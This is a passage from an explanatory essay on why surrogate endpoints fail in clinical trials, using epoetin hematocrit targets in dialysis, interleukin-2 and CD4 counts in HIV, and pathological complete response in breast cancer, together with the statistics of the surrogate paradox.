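Both results can be true because the trial randomly assigned each patient's target, but not the hematocrit each patient reached. Peter Bárány, commenting on the trial for the kidney-medicine site HDCN in 1998, pointed out that inflammation, malnutrition and too little dialysis all make patients respond poorly to epoetin and increase their risk of death. Because of these confounders, patients with a high hematocrit would tend to be healthier even if raising it did no good.

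In the invented example below, each group has 60 robust patients who respond well to the drug and 40 frail patients who respond poorly.

| | Hematocrit reached | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lower target: 60 robust patients | 32% | 9 (15%) |
| Lower target: 40 frail patients | 28% | 16 (40%) |
| Higher target: 60 robust patients | 42% | 12 (20%) |
| Higher target: 40 frail patients | 34% | 20 (50%) |

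In both groups, patients with higher hematocrit are much less likely to die. Yet more patients die under the higher target (32, versus 25 under the lower one), because the extra drug harms robust and frail patients alike. Differences in hematocrit within a group mostly reflect how robust the patients are, so the drug's effect has to be measured by comparing the two groups.

Confounding can explain why the correlation wrongly predicted a benefit, but not why the higher target caused harm, because randomisation had made the groups similar. Fleming thought clotting was the likely cause. A dialysis machine draws blood through an access, usually a surgical connection between an artery and a vein. The access clotted in 39% of patients with the higher target, about 10 percentage points more than in the other patients. Bárány suggested that one such clot can lead to a hospital stay, repeated operations,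 infection and poor dialysis. He saw no evidence in the 1998 article of more clots elsewhere in the body, but according to Coyne, the FDA's copy of the report did contain such evidence. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) added eight later trials and again found more clotting and more deaths with higher targets.

Clotting may not be the whole explanation. Besarab reported similar causes of death in the two groups, and patients with the higher target also received more intravenous iron and less effective dialysis.

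It is also unclear whether the drug or the extra red cells did the damage. A higher hematocrit makes blood thicker, so some of the harm may have come through the surrogate itself. In that case hematocrit would be on the causal pathway, but patients would do best at a level below normal. If high doses of epoetin promote clotting directly, the case is a straightforward example of failure D. The trials can't easily separate these explanations, because patients with higher targets received more drug and had more red cells. In a trial of 989 cancer patients, those on darbepoetin, a longer-acting relative of epoetin, survived for a median of 8 months, compared with 10.8 months on placebo. Thick blood is unlikely to explain the difference, because median haemoglobin on darbepoetin was only 10.6 g/dL. But these drugs may also speed tumour growth, so the result may not apply to kidney patients.

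### Later trials in kidney disease

Investigators later tested higher targets in people with kidney disease who didn't yet need dialysis. The table gives results from the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Epogen, a brand of epoetin. Ratios above 1 mean patients with the higher target did worse.

| Trial | Patients | Haemoglobin targets (g/dL) | Median reached (g/dL) | Main combined outcome (95% confidence interval) | Other result (95% confidence interval) |
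|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit | 1,265 | 14.0 and 10.0 | 12.6 and 10.3 | 1.28 (1.06–1.56) | Death: 1.27 (1.04–1.54) |
| CHOIR | 1,432 | 13.5 and 11.3 | 13.0 and 11.4 | 1.34 (1.03–1.74) | Death: 1.48 (0.97–2.27) |
| TREAT | 4,038 | 13.0 and at least 9.0 | 12.5 and 10.6 | 1.05 (0.94–1.17) | Stroke: 1.92 (1.38–2.68) |

In CHOIR, 125 of 715 patients assigned to the higher haemoglobin target died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 97 of 717 assigned to the lower target. The investigators stopped the trial early. Quality of life improved by similar amounts in both groups, so the higher target gave patients no noticeable extra benefit.

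TREAT is the most informative of the three because it was the largest and used a placebo. All its patients had type 2 diabetes. Half received darbepoetin, and the other half received a placebo unless their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL. Darbepoetin didn't reduce deaths and cardiovascular events overall, but strokes were nearly twice as common, at 2.1% of patients a year compared with 1.1%. Among patients who had already had a stroke, the annual rates were 5.2% and 1.9%.

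CREATE, a smaller trial of 603 patients, had less discouraging results. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* reports 58 cardiovascular events with full correction of anaemia and 47 with partial correction, a difference that chance could explain. The full-correction group reported better general health and physical function, but more of them later needed dialysis.

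The evidence is stronger for cardiovascular harm than for deaths. The UK's Renal Association reviewed pooled trials for its guideline and found no significant difference in mortality between higher and lower targets, whether or not patients were on dialysis. Among patients not yet on dialysis, adverse cardiovascular events were 24% more common with higher targets (95% confidence interval 2% to 51%). None of these trials found the large reduction in deaths that the correlation had led doctors to expect.

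### When a larger change stops helping

A treatment can improve patients' outcomes through the surrogate at first and then do more harm than good as the dose rises. In an invented example, suppose that raising haemoglobin by *x* g/dL prevents 12*x* deaths per 1,000 patients by relieving anaemia, while the drug causes 3*x*² deaths by promoting clots. The harm grows faster than the benefit because each further rise takes a larger dose. The net number of deaths prevented is

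$$12x - 3x^2$$

A rise of 1 g/dL prevents 9 deaths and a rise of 2 g/dL prevents 12. At 4 g/dL the benefit disappears, and at 5 g/dL the treatment causes 15 additional deaths. A researcher who had seen only the trial of a 1 g/dL rise and assumed the benefit was proportional would have expected a 5 g/dL rise to prevent 45. The early trial would have been accurate, but the researcher would have been wrong to extend its result to a change nobody had tested.

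Treating to a target makes this worse, because the patients who respond least get the largest dose increases. In the erythropoietin trials, higher targets typically required two to three times as much drug. A later analysis of CHOIR found that high doses and missing the target were both associated with worse outcomes, although sicker patients would have been more likely to have both. The Epogen label now warns that if a patient hasn't responded after 12 weeks of rising doses, a further increase is unlikely to help and may add to the risk.

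Fleming's talk includes a similar result from diabetes. Haemoglobin A1c reflects a patient's average blood sugar over recent months, and doctors use it to judge whether treatment is working. But in the ACCORD trial, an aggressive strategy to lower it to normal increased mortality.

There is limited evidence that a modest rise in haemoglobin is safe for patients with anaemia. Birnie, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients*, used the records of 8,628 UK patients to estimate what a randomised trial of different haemoglobin targets would have found. Compared with a target of 9.5–11.5 g/dL, a target of 10.5–12.5 g/dL had a hazard ratio for death of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.12) over eight months. For a target of 12.5–14.5 g/dL, the ratio was 1.20 (0.94 to 1.54). These estimates are consistent with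 harm from only the larger rise, but both intervals include no difference. Few patients' treatment matched the highest target for long, and the hazard ratio for that target fell to 1.03 when the team limited the influence of the most heavily weighted patients. The study also excluded patients who responded very poorly to the drug, who may face the greatest danger.

The FDA is more cautious about moderate doses. It states on the Epogen label that no trial has found a haemoglobin target or a dose that avoids the added risk of death, stroke and other serious cardiovascular events. It also considers improvements in fatigue and quality of life unproven, despite earlier reports of them. It therefore tells doctors to use the lowest dose that reduces the need for blood transfusions, instead of aiming for a normal haemoglobin level.

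## Interleukin-2 in HIV: one failed surrogate with several possible causes

Trials of related drugs helped researchers work out which failures had occurred with torcetrapib. The failure of interleukin-2 in HIV is harder to explain. In two large trials it raised the CD4 count, a blood measurement that predicts illness in people with HIV, but patients who received it fell ill or died about as often as patients who did not receive it. The investigators offered two explanations, which correspond to failures A and D. The results are compatible with both explanations and with several others.

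### Why doctors tried to raise CD4 counts

HIV destroys CD4 T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune response. The CD4 count is the number of these cells in a cubic millimetre of blood. As the count falls, patients become vulnerable to opportunistic diseases, the infections and cancers that a healthy immune system usually keeps in check. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying, and the count then usually rises, which doctors take as an important sign that the drugs are working.

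Interleukin-2 is a natural protein that regulates how many CD4 cells the body makes and how long they survive. Injections of a synthetic version, added to antiretroviral drugs, raise the CD4 count more than the drugs alone. A trial published in October 1996 also suggested, according to *Interleukin-2 study shows impressive results*, that the additional cells were functional and might therefore prevent infections, but nobody yet knew whether patients would be healthier.

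### ESPRIT and SILCAAT

Two trials, ESPRIT and SILCAAT, answered this question. The US National Institutes of Health (2009) announced their results in *IL-2 Immunotherapy Fails to Benefit HIV-Infected Individuals Already Taking Antiretrovirals*. Investigators randomly assigned more than 5,800 people to take antiretroviral drugs with or without interleukin-2. Patients in the interleukin-2 group injected it twice a day for five days every eight weeks, for at least three cycles in ESPRIT and six in SILCAAT. They could have more cycles later to keep their CD4 counts up.

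The hazard ratios and average CD4 gains below are those the investigators published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* later in 2009. Most of the other figures come from Geffen's conference report, *Major studies rule out any benefit of Interleukin-2 (IL-2)*. Where a cell gives two numbers, the first is for the interleukin-2 group.

| | ESPRIT | SILCAAT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,111 | 1,695 |
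| CD4 count needed to enter | 300 or more | 50 to 299 |
| Median count at the start | about 450 | about 200 |
| Median follow-up | 7 years | just under 8 years |
| Average CD4 gain over the control group | about 160 | 53 |
| Opportunistic disease or death, per 100 patients a year | 1.13 and 1.21 | 1.92 and 2.12 |
| Hazard ratio for disease or death (95% confidence interval) | 0.94 (0.75–1.16) | 0.91 (0.70–1.18) |
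| Deaths | 107 and 116 | 81 and 77 |

If the CD4 count had predicted the effect correctly, the gain in ESPRIT should have produced a hazard ratio of 0.74, or 26% less disease and death. The trial's confidence interval just excludes that figure. The pooled hazard ratio for the two trials was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.09), which is compatible with a reduction of up to 22%. Geffen's conclusion that the trials together rule out even a modest benefit is therefore too strong.

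Interleukin-2 also had serious side effects. In ESPRIT, the interleukin-2 group had 466 grade 4 events (the most severe category of non-fatal illness) and the control group had 383, a hazard ratio of 1.23 (P = 0.003). NATAP's *IL-2 in HIV* reports vascular events in 40 patients on interleukin-2 and 14 controls, most often deep vein clots. In SILCAAT, which used a lower dose, the interleukin-2 group had twice as many grade 4 events as the control group in the first year (38 against 19), but no excess after that.

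### Poorly working cells or a cancelled benefit

James Neaton, who led the network that ran ESPRIT, suggested that the types of CD4 cell that interleukin-2 produces may not protect the patient. This would be failure A, because the drug would raise the count without changing whatever the count normally reflects. The label fits a little awkwardly because CD4 cells do protect people from opportunistic diseases, so they are on the causal pathway. But the blood test counts every CD4 cell, whether or not it works. If the surrogate is defined as working CD4 cells, then on Neaton's explanation interleukin-2 never improved it.

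Neaton also suggested that the cells work at least somewhat, or that the drug has some modest benefit, but that the drug's side effects cancel the gain, which would be failure D.

A smaller trial, STALWART, seems at first to support the idea that the cells work poorly. It gave interleukin-2 to people with early HIV infection who were not on continuous antiretroviral treatment. *Effects of Intermittent IL-2 Alone or with Peri-Cycle Antiretroviral Therapy* reports that over about 19 months, 12 people in the two interleukin-2 groups developed an opportunistic disease or died, compared with one in the untreated group. One patient developed toxoplasmosis with a recent CD4 count of 371, and another *Pneumocystis* pneumonia with a count of 390. Both diseases are unusual at counts that high, so these patients' cells may have protected them less than the same number of cells usually would.

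But interleukin-2 could also have made patients more vulnerable in some other way, which would again be failure D. The hazard ratio of 5.84 is also very imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 45.11), because the control group had only one event. *Long-Term Effects of Intermittent IL-2 in HIV Infection* reports a lower ratio of 1.45 after patients stopped the drug. A drop would be expected if the drug itself had been doing harm, but chance could easily explain it.

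Harm from interleukin-2 could have cancelled a benefit on the outcome ESPRIT measured only by causing opportunistic diseases or deaths. A clot that the patient survives is a serious harm, but it doesn't count as either. The control group had 121 events per 10,000 patient-years. If the additional cells had worked as predicted, the interleukin-2 group would have had about 90, but it had 113. To account for the difference, the drug would have had to cause about 23 deaths or opportunistic diseases per 10,000 patient-years. The excess of grade 4 events was only about 60 per 10,000 patient-years, so toxicity would have had to be fatal unusually often or to cause opportunistic diseases as well. A smaller benefit would have needed less harm to cancel it.

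Non-fatal opportunistic diseases test the cells more directly, since clots and heart trouble shouldn't affect them much. Across both trials, 267 patients on interleukin-2 had an opportunistic disease or died, and 188 of them died. The other 79 had an opportunistic disease and survived, 12% fewer than the 90 in the control group, which was nearly the same size. This looks more like weak cells than a large benefit hidden by toxicity, but with so few cases the true reduction could still be 26%, or zero.

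### The same drug and a different outcome

The diagnosis is easier when the final outcome is HIV transmission from mother to child. In his Institute of Medicine talk, Fleming said that pregnant women with higher CD4 counts are much less likely to infect their babies, but that giving interleukin-2 late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission because the mother's CD4 count is not part of the mechanism. He named no trial, so the example is best read as an illustration of his reasoning. A likely confounder is the amount of virus in the mother's blood. More virus lowers her CD4 count and makes transmission more likely, and interleukin-2 doesn't remove the virus.

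This is clearly failure A, because even if the new cells worked perfectly, they would not be expected to stop the virus from reaching the baby. The same rise in cell count might have helped the mother's own health, which is why ESPRIT and SILCAAT were worth running.

### Other explanations that fit the trials

Failure B is also possible. Antiretroviral drugs suppress the virus, which reduces all the damage it does, including the loss of CD4 cells. In ESPRIT, interleukin-2 raised the CD4 count without significantly changing the amount of virus, so any damage the virus does by other routes, such as long-term inflammation, would have continued. But about 80% of patients already had little detectable virus when they joined, which limits how much this could explain. Of the four failures, the results exclude only Failure C as the main explanation, because it requires a benefit that the surrogate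 did not reflect.

The drug may also have raised the count most in patients who already had enough cells, for whom more may add little protection. ESPRIT's patients started with about 450 cells and, even without interleukin-2, spent only 9% of their time below 300. They gained 160 cells on the drug, while SILCAAT's patients, who started with about 200, gained 53. SILCAAT's lower dose may account for some of that gap, but within SILCAAT, too, patients with higher counts gained more.

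Doctors who saw a low count may also have changed the patient's treatment, and if the change helped, it could have hidden part of any benefit from interleukin-2. In SILCAAT, 37% of the control group started a new class of drug, compared with 31% of the interleukin-2 group (P = 0.02). In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) call these responses surrogate-directed treatment changes and consider them arguably the most important reason why a surrogate that predicts patients' outcomes can fail to predict a treatment's effect. None of the four diagrams includes them. The gap in SILCAAT was only six percentage points, so it is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

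### When the surrogate improves and patients get worse

Interleukin-2 didn't clearly make patients worse in the two large trials, so it isn't an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but harms patients. But statisticians have worked out what the paradox requires, and weaker versions of the same causes can eliminate a treatment's benefit.

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even when improving the surrogate helps patients on average. We can therefore know that a treatment improves the surrogate, and that the surrogate improves the outcome, without knowing whether the treatment helps or harms. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed that the paradox requires at least one of three things: a contrary direct effect, confounding between surrogate and outcome,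 or non-transitivity. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) restate these conditions in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*.

A contrary direct effect, the harmful case of failure D, occurs when a treatment causes harm without acting through the surrogate, and that harm outweighs any benefit the treatment produces through the surrogate. A direct effect can also be beneficial, as interferon gamma's apparently was, and the surrogate then misses that benefit (failure C).

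Confounding makes the surrogate look useful in failure A. Failure A alone predicts a useless treatment rather than a harmful one, because changing something that is only a marker does not affect the patient. Confounding produces a reversal only if improving the surrogate is itself harmful and the confounder hides this. That may have happened with erythropoietin, if thicker blood caused some of the harm while healthier patients tended to have higher haematocrits. Confounding can also contribute to failure B, because if severe disease worsens both the surrogate and the other pathways, the correlation will exaggerate the benefit of correcting the surrogate alone. But failure B cannot turn a benefit into harm, because the neglected pathways only continue as before.

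Non-transitivity means that the treatment raises the surrogate in some people, but a higher surrogate benefits different people. It does not correspond to any of the four failures. Suppose a treatment affects an outcome Y only through a surrogate S, higher values of both are better, and there are two kinds of patient.

| Share of patients | Treatment's effect on S | Effect on Y of each unit of S | Treatment's effect on Y |
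|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +10 | +0.1 | +1 |
| 20% | −10 | +1 | −10 |
| Average of all patients | +6 | +0.28 | −1.2 |

The treatment raises S by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, and raising S helps every patient. Yet Y changes by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average, because the minority whose S falls are the patients whose Y depends most on S. Multiplying the average change in S by the average effect of S on Y would have predicted a gain of 6 × 0.28 = 1.68.

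The multiplication fails because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If *a* is a patient's change in S and *b* is the effect of each unit of S on that patient, then

$$E[ab] = E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

where E is the average over patients and Cov, the covariance, is negative when patients with large *a* tend to have small *b*. Here it is −2.88, and 1.68 − 2.88 = −1.2. The diagrams of Fleming and DeMets cannot represent this, because an arrow between two boxes doesn't show how its strength varies from patient to patient. If interleukin-2 mostly raised the counts of people who already had enough cells, it had a milder form of the same problem. The covariance would have reduced the benefit, but it couldn't have reversed it unless the drug had lowered some patients' counts.

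Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, give an invented example from Chen's team about a heart-rhythm drug. Among 70% of patients, the drug raises the share with a controlled rhythm from 2% to 99%, but control raises their survival only from 98% to 99%. Among the other 30%, the drug lowers the share with a controlled rhythm from 98% to 79%, and survival in this group is 98% with control and 0% without it. Overall, the drug raises the share of patients with a controlled rhythm by 62 percentage points but lowers survival by almost 5 percentage points.

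Yin and colleagues attribute the failure in their example to an unmeasured confounder, patient type, which affects both heart rhythm and survival. The example also shows non-transitivity, so VanderWeele's conditions can overlap. The example is unlikely to describe the real deaths in CAST, because investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed.

### Why the results cannot settle the cause

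As Fleming noted in his talk, a trial shows only a treatment's net effect:

$$\text{net effect} = \text{effect through the surrogate} + \text{effect by other routes}$$

The trial measures the left side, but many pairs of numbers on the right side add up to the same figure. The three invented accounts of ESPRIT below show this. Each starts from the control group's 121 events per 10,000 patient-years and ends at the interleukin-2 group's 113.

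| Account | Events the additional cells prevent | Events the drug causes | Events left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cells help a little and the drug is harmless | 8 | 0 | 113 |
| The cells help moderately and the drug does some harm | 15 | 7 | 113 |
| The cells help as predicted and the drug does more harm | 31 | 23 | 113 |

A larger trial would give a more precise figure than 113, but would not show how to divide it among the possible causes. Even if the outcome exactly matched the prediction from the surrogate, a benefit and a harm could be cancelling each other out. That would matter to a doctor choosing a dose or a chemist designing the next drug, because a different dose or a new drug might keep the harm and lose the benefit.

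Geffen mentions a planned analysis of events by CD4 count. If patients on interleukin-2 had more disease than controls with the same count, the new cells might be weaker than ordinary ones, but toxicity would produce the same pattern. The comparison would also lose the protection of randomisation. A patient who reached 500 cells with interleukin-2 might have had only 340 without it, and so might have had more advanced HIV than a control patient who reached 500 unaided. Such a result would show that the count failed Prentice's condition of full capture, but not why it failed.

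Buyse and colleagues make a similar argument about cancer. When a treatment improves the surrogate but not survival, researchers often look for a biological reason, such as a drug that works better on the original tumour than on tumours that have spread. Buyse and colleagues call such explanations speculative, because no statistical analysis of the trial data can prove them, and unnecessary, because direct effects, confounding and changes of treatment are enough to produce the mismatch. They are right that the trial data cannot prove a biological explanation, but it can still be true, and researchers can test it with other evidence like the mouse experiments with torcetrapib.

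The most useful evidence about why interleukin-2 failed would come from a drug that raised the CD4 count by a different mechanism and had different side effects. If patients on that drug stayed healthier, toxicity or poorly functioning cells would become a more likely explanation for the interleukin-2 result. If they didn't, the CD4 count would look less useful as a target. Geffen reported in 2009 that some of the interleukin-2 researchers were looking at interleukin-7.

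### Ruling out harm without knowing the cause

A developer may not need to know why a surrogate fails if there is a way to rule out the worst result. Yin and colleagues derive a test for this. In its simplest form, the surrogate S and the outcome Y are each either bad (0) or good (1), the treatment Z acts only through S, and γ is the average gain in the chance of a good outcome from changing S from bad to good. The treatment must then help on average if

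$$\gamma > P(S=0 \mid Z=1) + P(S=1, Y=1 \mid Z=0)$$

The right side adds the share of treated patients whose surrogate is still bad to the share of untreated patients who already have both a good surrogate and a good outcome. In the worst case, the treatment wastes the whole of γ that falls on patients in the first share and takes away the good outcomes of patients in the second. If γ is larger than both together, some benefit must remain. In the heart-rhythm example the two shares are 7% and about 30%, so γ would have to exceed 37%. It is only 30%, and the test correctly fails to rule out harm. (Yin and colleagues give an alternative threshold, but in this example it is higher.)

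The test is close to the best possible, because when a treatment fails it, exactly the same data could have come from a population that the treatment harms on average. But γ is hard to obtain, since nobody can set a patient's CD4 count directly and every drug that changes it may have other effects. The simple form of the test also assumes that failure D is absent, although Yin and colleagues extend the test to treatments that act by other routes.

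Another approach uses past trials to estimate the probability that a new treatment which improves the surrogate will worsen the outcome. Statisticians pair each trial's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome, then estimate the probability from the spread of these pairs. Suppose past trials predict that a given improvement in the surrogate will bring a gain of 2 points in the outcome, with a standard deviation of 2 between trials. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the risk of harm is about 16%. If a larger improvement predicts a gain of 4 points with the same standard deviation, the risk is about 2%.

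Shafie Khorassani and colleagues point out that the risk therefore depends on the size of the effects and on how closely they correlate. A surrogate with an excellent correlation can still mislead when the benefits are small, and one with a weak correlation can be fairly safe when they are large. The researchers also extend the method to estimate the risk for each group of patients, since a treatment that is safe on average may be riskier for some groups.

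These estimates assume that the new treatment resembles the old ones. Trials of antiretroviral drugs alone would have given little warning about interleukin-2, because every drug in them raised the CD4 count by suppressing the virus. In the National Institutes of Health announcement, Yves Levy, who led SILCAAT, called the count a key measure of success for antiretroviral drugs. But he said doctors can't rely on it to predict whether treatments that act on the immune system will improve patients' health.

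## Tumour disappearance before breast cancer surgery: a link between patients that failed across treatments

Statisticians usually validate a surrogate by testing for trial-level surrogacy. They check across many randomised trials whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the final outcome most. Pathological complete response in breast cancer failed this test, even though it predicts very well which patients will stay free of the disease.

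### Patients with no tumour left at surgery

Many patients with early breast cancer take drugs to shrink the tumour before surgery (neoadjuvant treatment). A pathologist then examines the tissue removed in surgery. If no invasive cancer remains in the breast or the nearby lymph nodes, the patient has had a pathological complete response (pCR). Investigators know this result within months, but they may wait many years to compare relapses and deaths.

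*Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer* (Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 trials with 11,955 patients to test whether pCR could stand in for those later outcomes. The team measured event-free survival, the time until the cancer becomes inoperable, returns or spreads, or the patient dies. Under the strictest definition of pCR, which also rules out non-invasive cancer in the milk ducts, responders had a hazard ratio of 0.44 for these events compared with other patients (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.51). The rest of the analysis used a slightly looser definition that allows non-invasive cancer. About 18% of patients met it, and their death rate was 64% lower than other patients'.

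The association held when the team adjusted for age, tumour stage, grade and other recorded factors. But it compares patients who responded with patients who didn't, whichever drugs they took. Some tumours may be easier to kill, so confounding may explain part of the association, as with the link between haematocrit and survival in dialysis patients.

### What the R-squared measures

A trial-level analysis compares treatments instead of patients. Cortazar and colleagues kept only patients who had been randomly assigned to a treatment, which left 9,440 patients in ten treatment comparisons. Each comparison gave two treatment effects, an odds ratio for pCR and a hazard ratio for event-free survival. In the NOAH trial, for example, investigators added trastuzumab to chemotherapy for patients with HER2-positive cancer, in which tumour cells carry too much of a growth-promoting protein that the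 drug blocks. With trastuzumab, 35% of patients had a pCR, compared with 15% without it, an odds ratio of 3.04.

The team took the logarithm of both effects, so that doubling and halving count as equal and opposite changes, and plotted each comparison as a point. It then fitted a straight line, giving larger comparisons more weight. The coefficient of determination, or R-squared, measures how closely the points follow the line. In its basic form it is

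$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the log hazard ratio in comparison *i*, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the value on the line, *ȳ* is the weighted average and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the number of patients. If every point lies on the line, R-squared is 1. If the line predicts no better than the average does, R-squared is 0. Cortazar and colleagues also adjusted for the imprecision of each trial's estimates.

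The invented example below has four new treatments, each tested in a trial of the same size.

| Odds ratio for pCR | Hazard ratio if pCR is a good surrogate | Hazard ratio if pCR is a poor surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 3.0 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| **R-squared** | **1.00** | **0.03** |

Both columns contain the same four hazard ratios, so the two sets of treatments are equally effective overall. With the good surrogate, a developer who chose the treatment that produced the most complete responses would choose the best one. With the poor surrogate, the best treatment has the second-smallest effect on pCR.

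In the real trials, the treatments' effects on pCR accounted for about 3% of the variation in their effects on event-free survival (R-squared 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.25). For overall survival, R-squared was 0.24, but the interval of 0.00 to 0.70 is too wide to be of much use.

### Too few trials or a poor surrogate

Defenders of pCR replied that the ten comparisons were too few and too alike. Cortazar and colleagues themselves noted that, apart from NOAH, the treatments generally changed the response rate by only 1 to 11 percentage points, and that most trials included patients with several types of breast cancer.

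A calculation supports the objection. Suppose that 40% of non-responders and 20% of responders relapse within five years, and that the response itself causes the difference. A drug that raises the response rate from 15% to 25% then lowers the overall relapse rate from 37% to 35%. Chance can easily hide a difference of two percentage points, so a real relationship might not appear in ten comparisons.

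Conforti, Pala and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of pathological complete response as surrogate endpoint*, repeated the analysis with 54 trials and 32,611 patients. The trials covered more kinds of drug, and in one of them a complete response was three times as common on the new treatment. R-squared was only 0.14 for disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, and 0.08 for overall survival. Reporting guidelines for such analyses class values below 0.5 as weak and values of 0.7 or more as strong. The correlation was similarly weak within HER2-positive cancer, so mixing cancer types doesn't seem to be the main reason for it. *Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer* reports no trial-level correlation in that disease.

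Conforti and colleagues also calculated the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would let investigators confidently predict a benefit. A new breast cancer treatment would have to make complete responses 5.19 times as common before investigators could predict better disease-free survival, and none of the 54 trials came close to that. The team could not find a threshold for overall survival.

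The FDA accepts pCR for accelerated approval but not full approval. Cortazar and colleagues, several of whom worked at the agency, argued that a drug with a marked effect on pCR could still be reasonably likely to help patients. Conforti and colleagues concluded that trials meant to win approval should not use pCR as their primary endpoint. The threshold of 5.19 supports Conforti and colleagues' view, although the FDA limits the damage from a drug that turns out not to work by requiring later evidence.

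### When doctors act on the result

As in the interleukin-2 trials, doctors may change a patient's treatment after seeing the surrogate result. Buyse and colleagues give the example of breast cancer patients who receive stronger treatment after surgery if their tumours survived the first drugs.

Suppose an old drug produces complete responses in 20% of patients and a new one in 40%. Within five years, 10% of responders and 40% of non-responders relapse.

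| Treatment after surgery | Relapses, old drug | Relapses, new drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 34% | 28% | 6 points |
| Extra drug halves non-responders' risk | 18% | 16% | 2 points |
| Extra drug cuts non-responders' risk to 10% | 10% | 10% | None |

In the last row, more patients on the old drug receive the extra treatment, which makes up for their lower pCR rate. A trial would find a large effect on pCR and none on relapse, even though the new drug is no less effective than in the other rows and pCR is still on the causal pathway.

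This probably explains little of the weak correlation that Conforti and colleagues found, because they accepted trials with additional treatment after surgery only if all participants received the same one. It could matter more in future trials, as doctors increasingly choose the next drug according to how the tumour responded. Buyse and colleagues expect the problem to be especially pronounced for markers that doctors measure repeatedly, such as tumour DNA in the blood.

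### Surrogates that passed

Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate in HER2-positive breast cancer. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of eight trials of anti-HER2 drugs given after surgery, with 21,480 patients in total. R-squared for overall survival was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00), though the analysis left out one outlying trial. Disease-free survival also gives results much sooner, because it takes about six years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die.

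Recurrence of colon cancer after surgery is another successful surrogate. In his Institute of Medicine talk, Fleming described a meta-analysis of 18 trials in which treatments that delayed or reduced recurrence had a proportionate effect on survival. He also considered blood pressure validated for the drug classes and outcomes that the large trials had covered. He was more cautious about viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood. He thought a treatment that kept the virus undetectable for a year in patients with CD4 counts below 150 would probably also reduce AIDS-related illness and death. Whether this held over the long term for newly infected people was a much harder question, although a surrogate would be more useful there.

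In the two cancers, the surrogate comes late in the disease. Cancer usually returns before it kills, so a treatment has few ways to change survival without changing recurrence. Disease-free survival also counts deaths as events, so some agreement with overall survival is automatic. Viral load measures the cause of the illness directly, and Fleming trusted it most in patients already close to AIDS. High blood pressure can precede a stroke by decades, but it helps cause strokes, and investigators had tested many drugs that lower it. All these surrogates lie on a main causal pathway and have evidence from trials of the kind of treatment in question.

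Fleming remarked that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". Colon cancer recurs so soon before death that measuring recurrence saves only a modest amount of time. HER2-positive breast cancer is an exception, with seven years saved, but the general pattern appears in 11 trials of neoadjuvant treatment with 12,247 patients. *Surrogate End Points for Overall Survival in Neoadjuvant Randomized Clinical Trials* (Conforti and Loibl, 2025) gives the figures for the first two surrogates, and The ASCO Post's *Distant Disease–Free Survival as a Surrogate for Overall Survival* gives those for the last.

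| Surrogate | R-squared for overall survival (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Pathological complete response | 0.07 (0.00–0.48) |
| Time until invasive cancer returns or the patient dies | 0.46 (0.08–0.71) |
| Time until cancer appears elsewhere in the body or the patient dies | 0.91 (0.82–1.00) |

The analysts used a different statistical method for the last row, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even the best of these surrogates was weak in cancers that grow in response to hormones, with an R-squared of 0.33 in HER2-negative disease and 0.11 in HER2-positive disease. The reason is unclear, and both intervals are wide.

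### How a validated surrogate can stop working

Progression-free survival, which did not show nivolumab's benefit in one kind of lung cancer, looked like a much weaker surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer when more trials were analysed. R-squared for overall survival was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.00) in ten trials with 1,744 patients, but 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) in a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients.

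Buyse and colleagues attribute the fall to better treatment after the tumour starts growing again. In the earlier trials, the only drugs available at that stage were based on fluorouracil, an old chemotherapy drug. If patients live about six months after progression whatever they took before, a drug that delays progression by three months also lengthens life by about three months. If later treatments keep some patients alive for two more years, differences in those treatments can easily outweigh a three-month delay. Patients in the control group may also receive the new drug after their tumours progress, which would shrink the survival gap further.

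The later trials may also have tested different drugs from the earlier ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subsequent treatment. But the two intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A surrogate can evidently lose much of its value even when the disease's biology and the measurement method stay the same.

A new class of drug can have the same effect at once. Fleming calls the use of an established surrogate for a new kind of treatment "bridging", and gives blood lipids as an example. In 50 trials of early treatments, LDL cholesterol fell by 10% without any improvement in overall survival. Statins later lowered LDL by 30%, and reductions in LDL began to predict longer survival. Torcetrapib then improved both LDL and HDL but increased deaths. Fleming said he would ideally validate every surrogate separately for each class of treatment.

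### An objection to comparing trials

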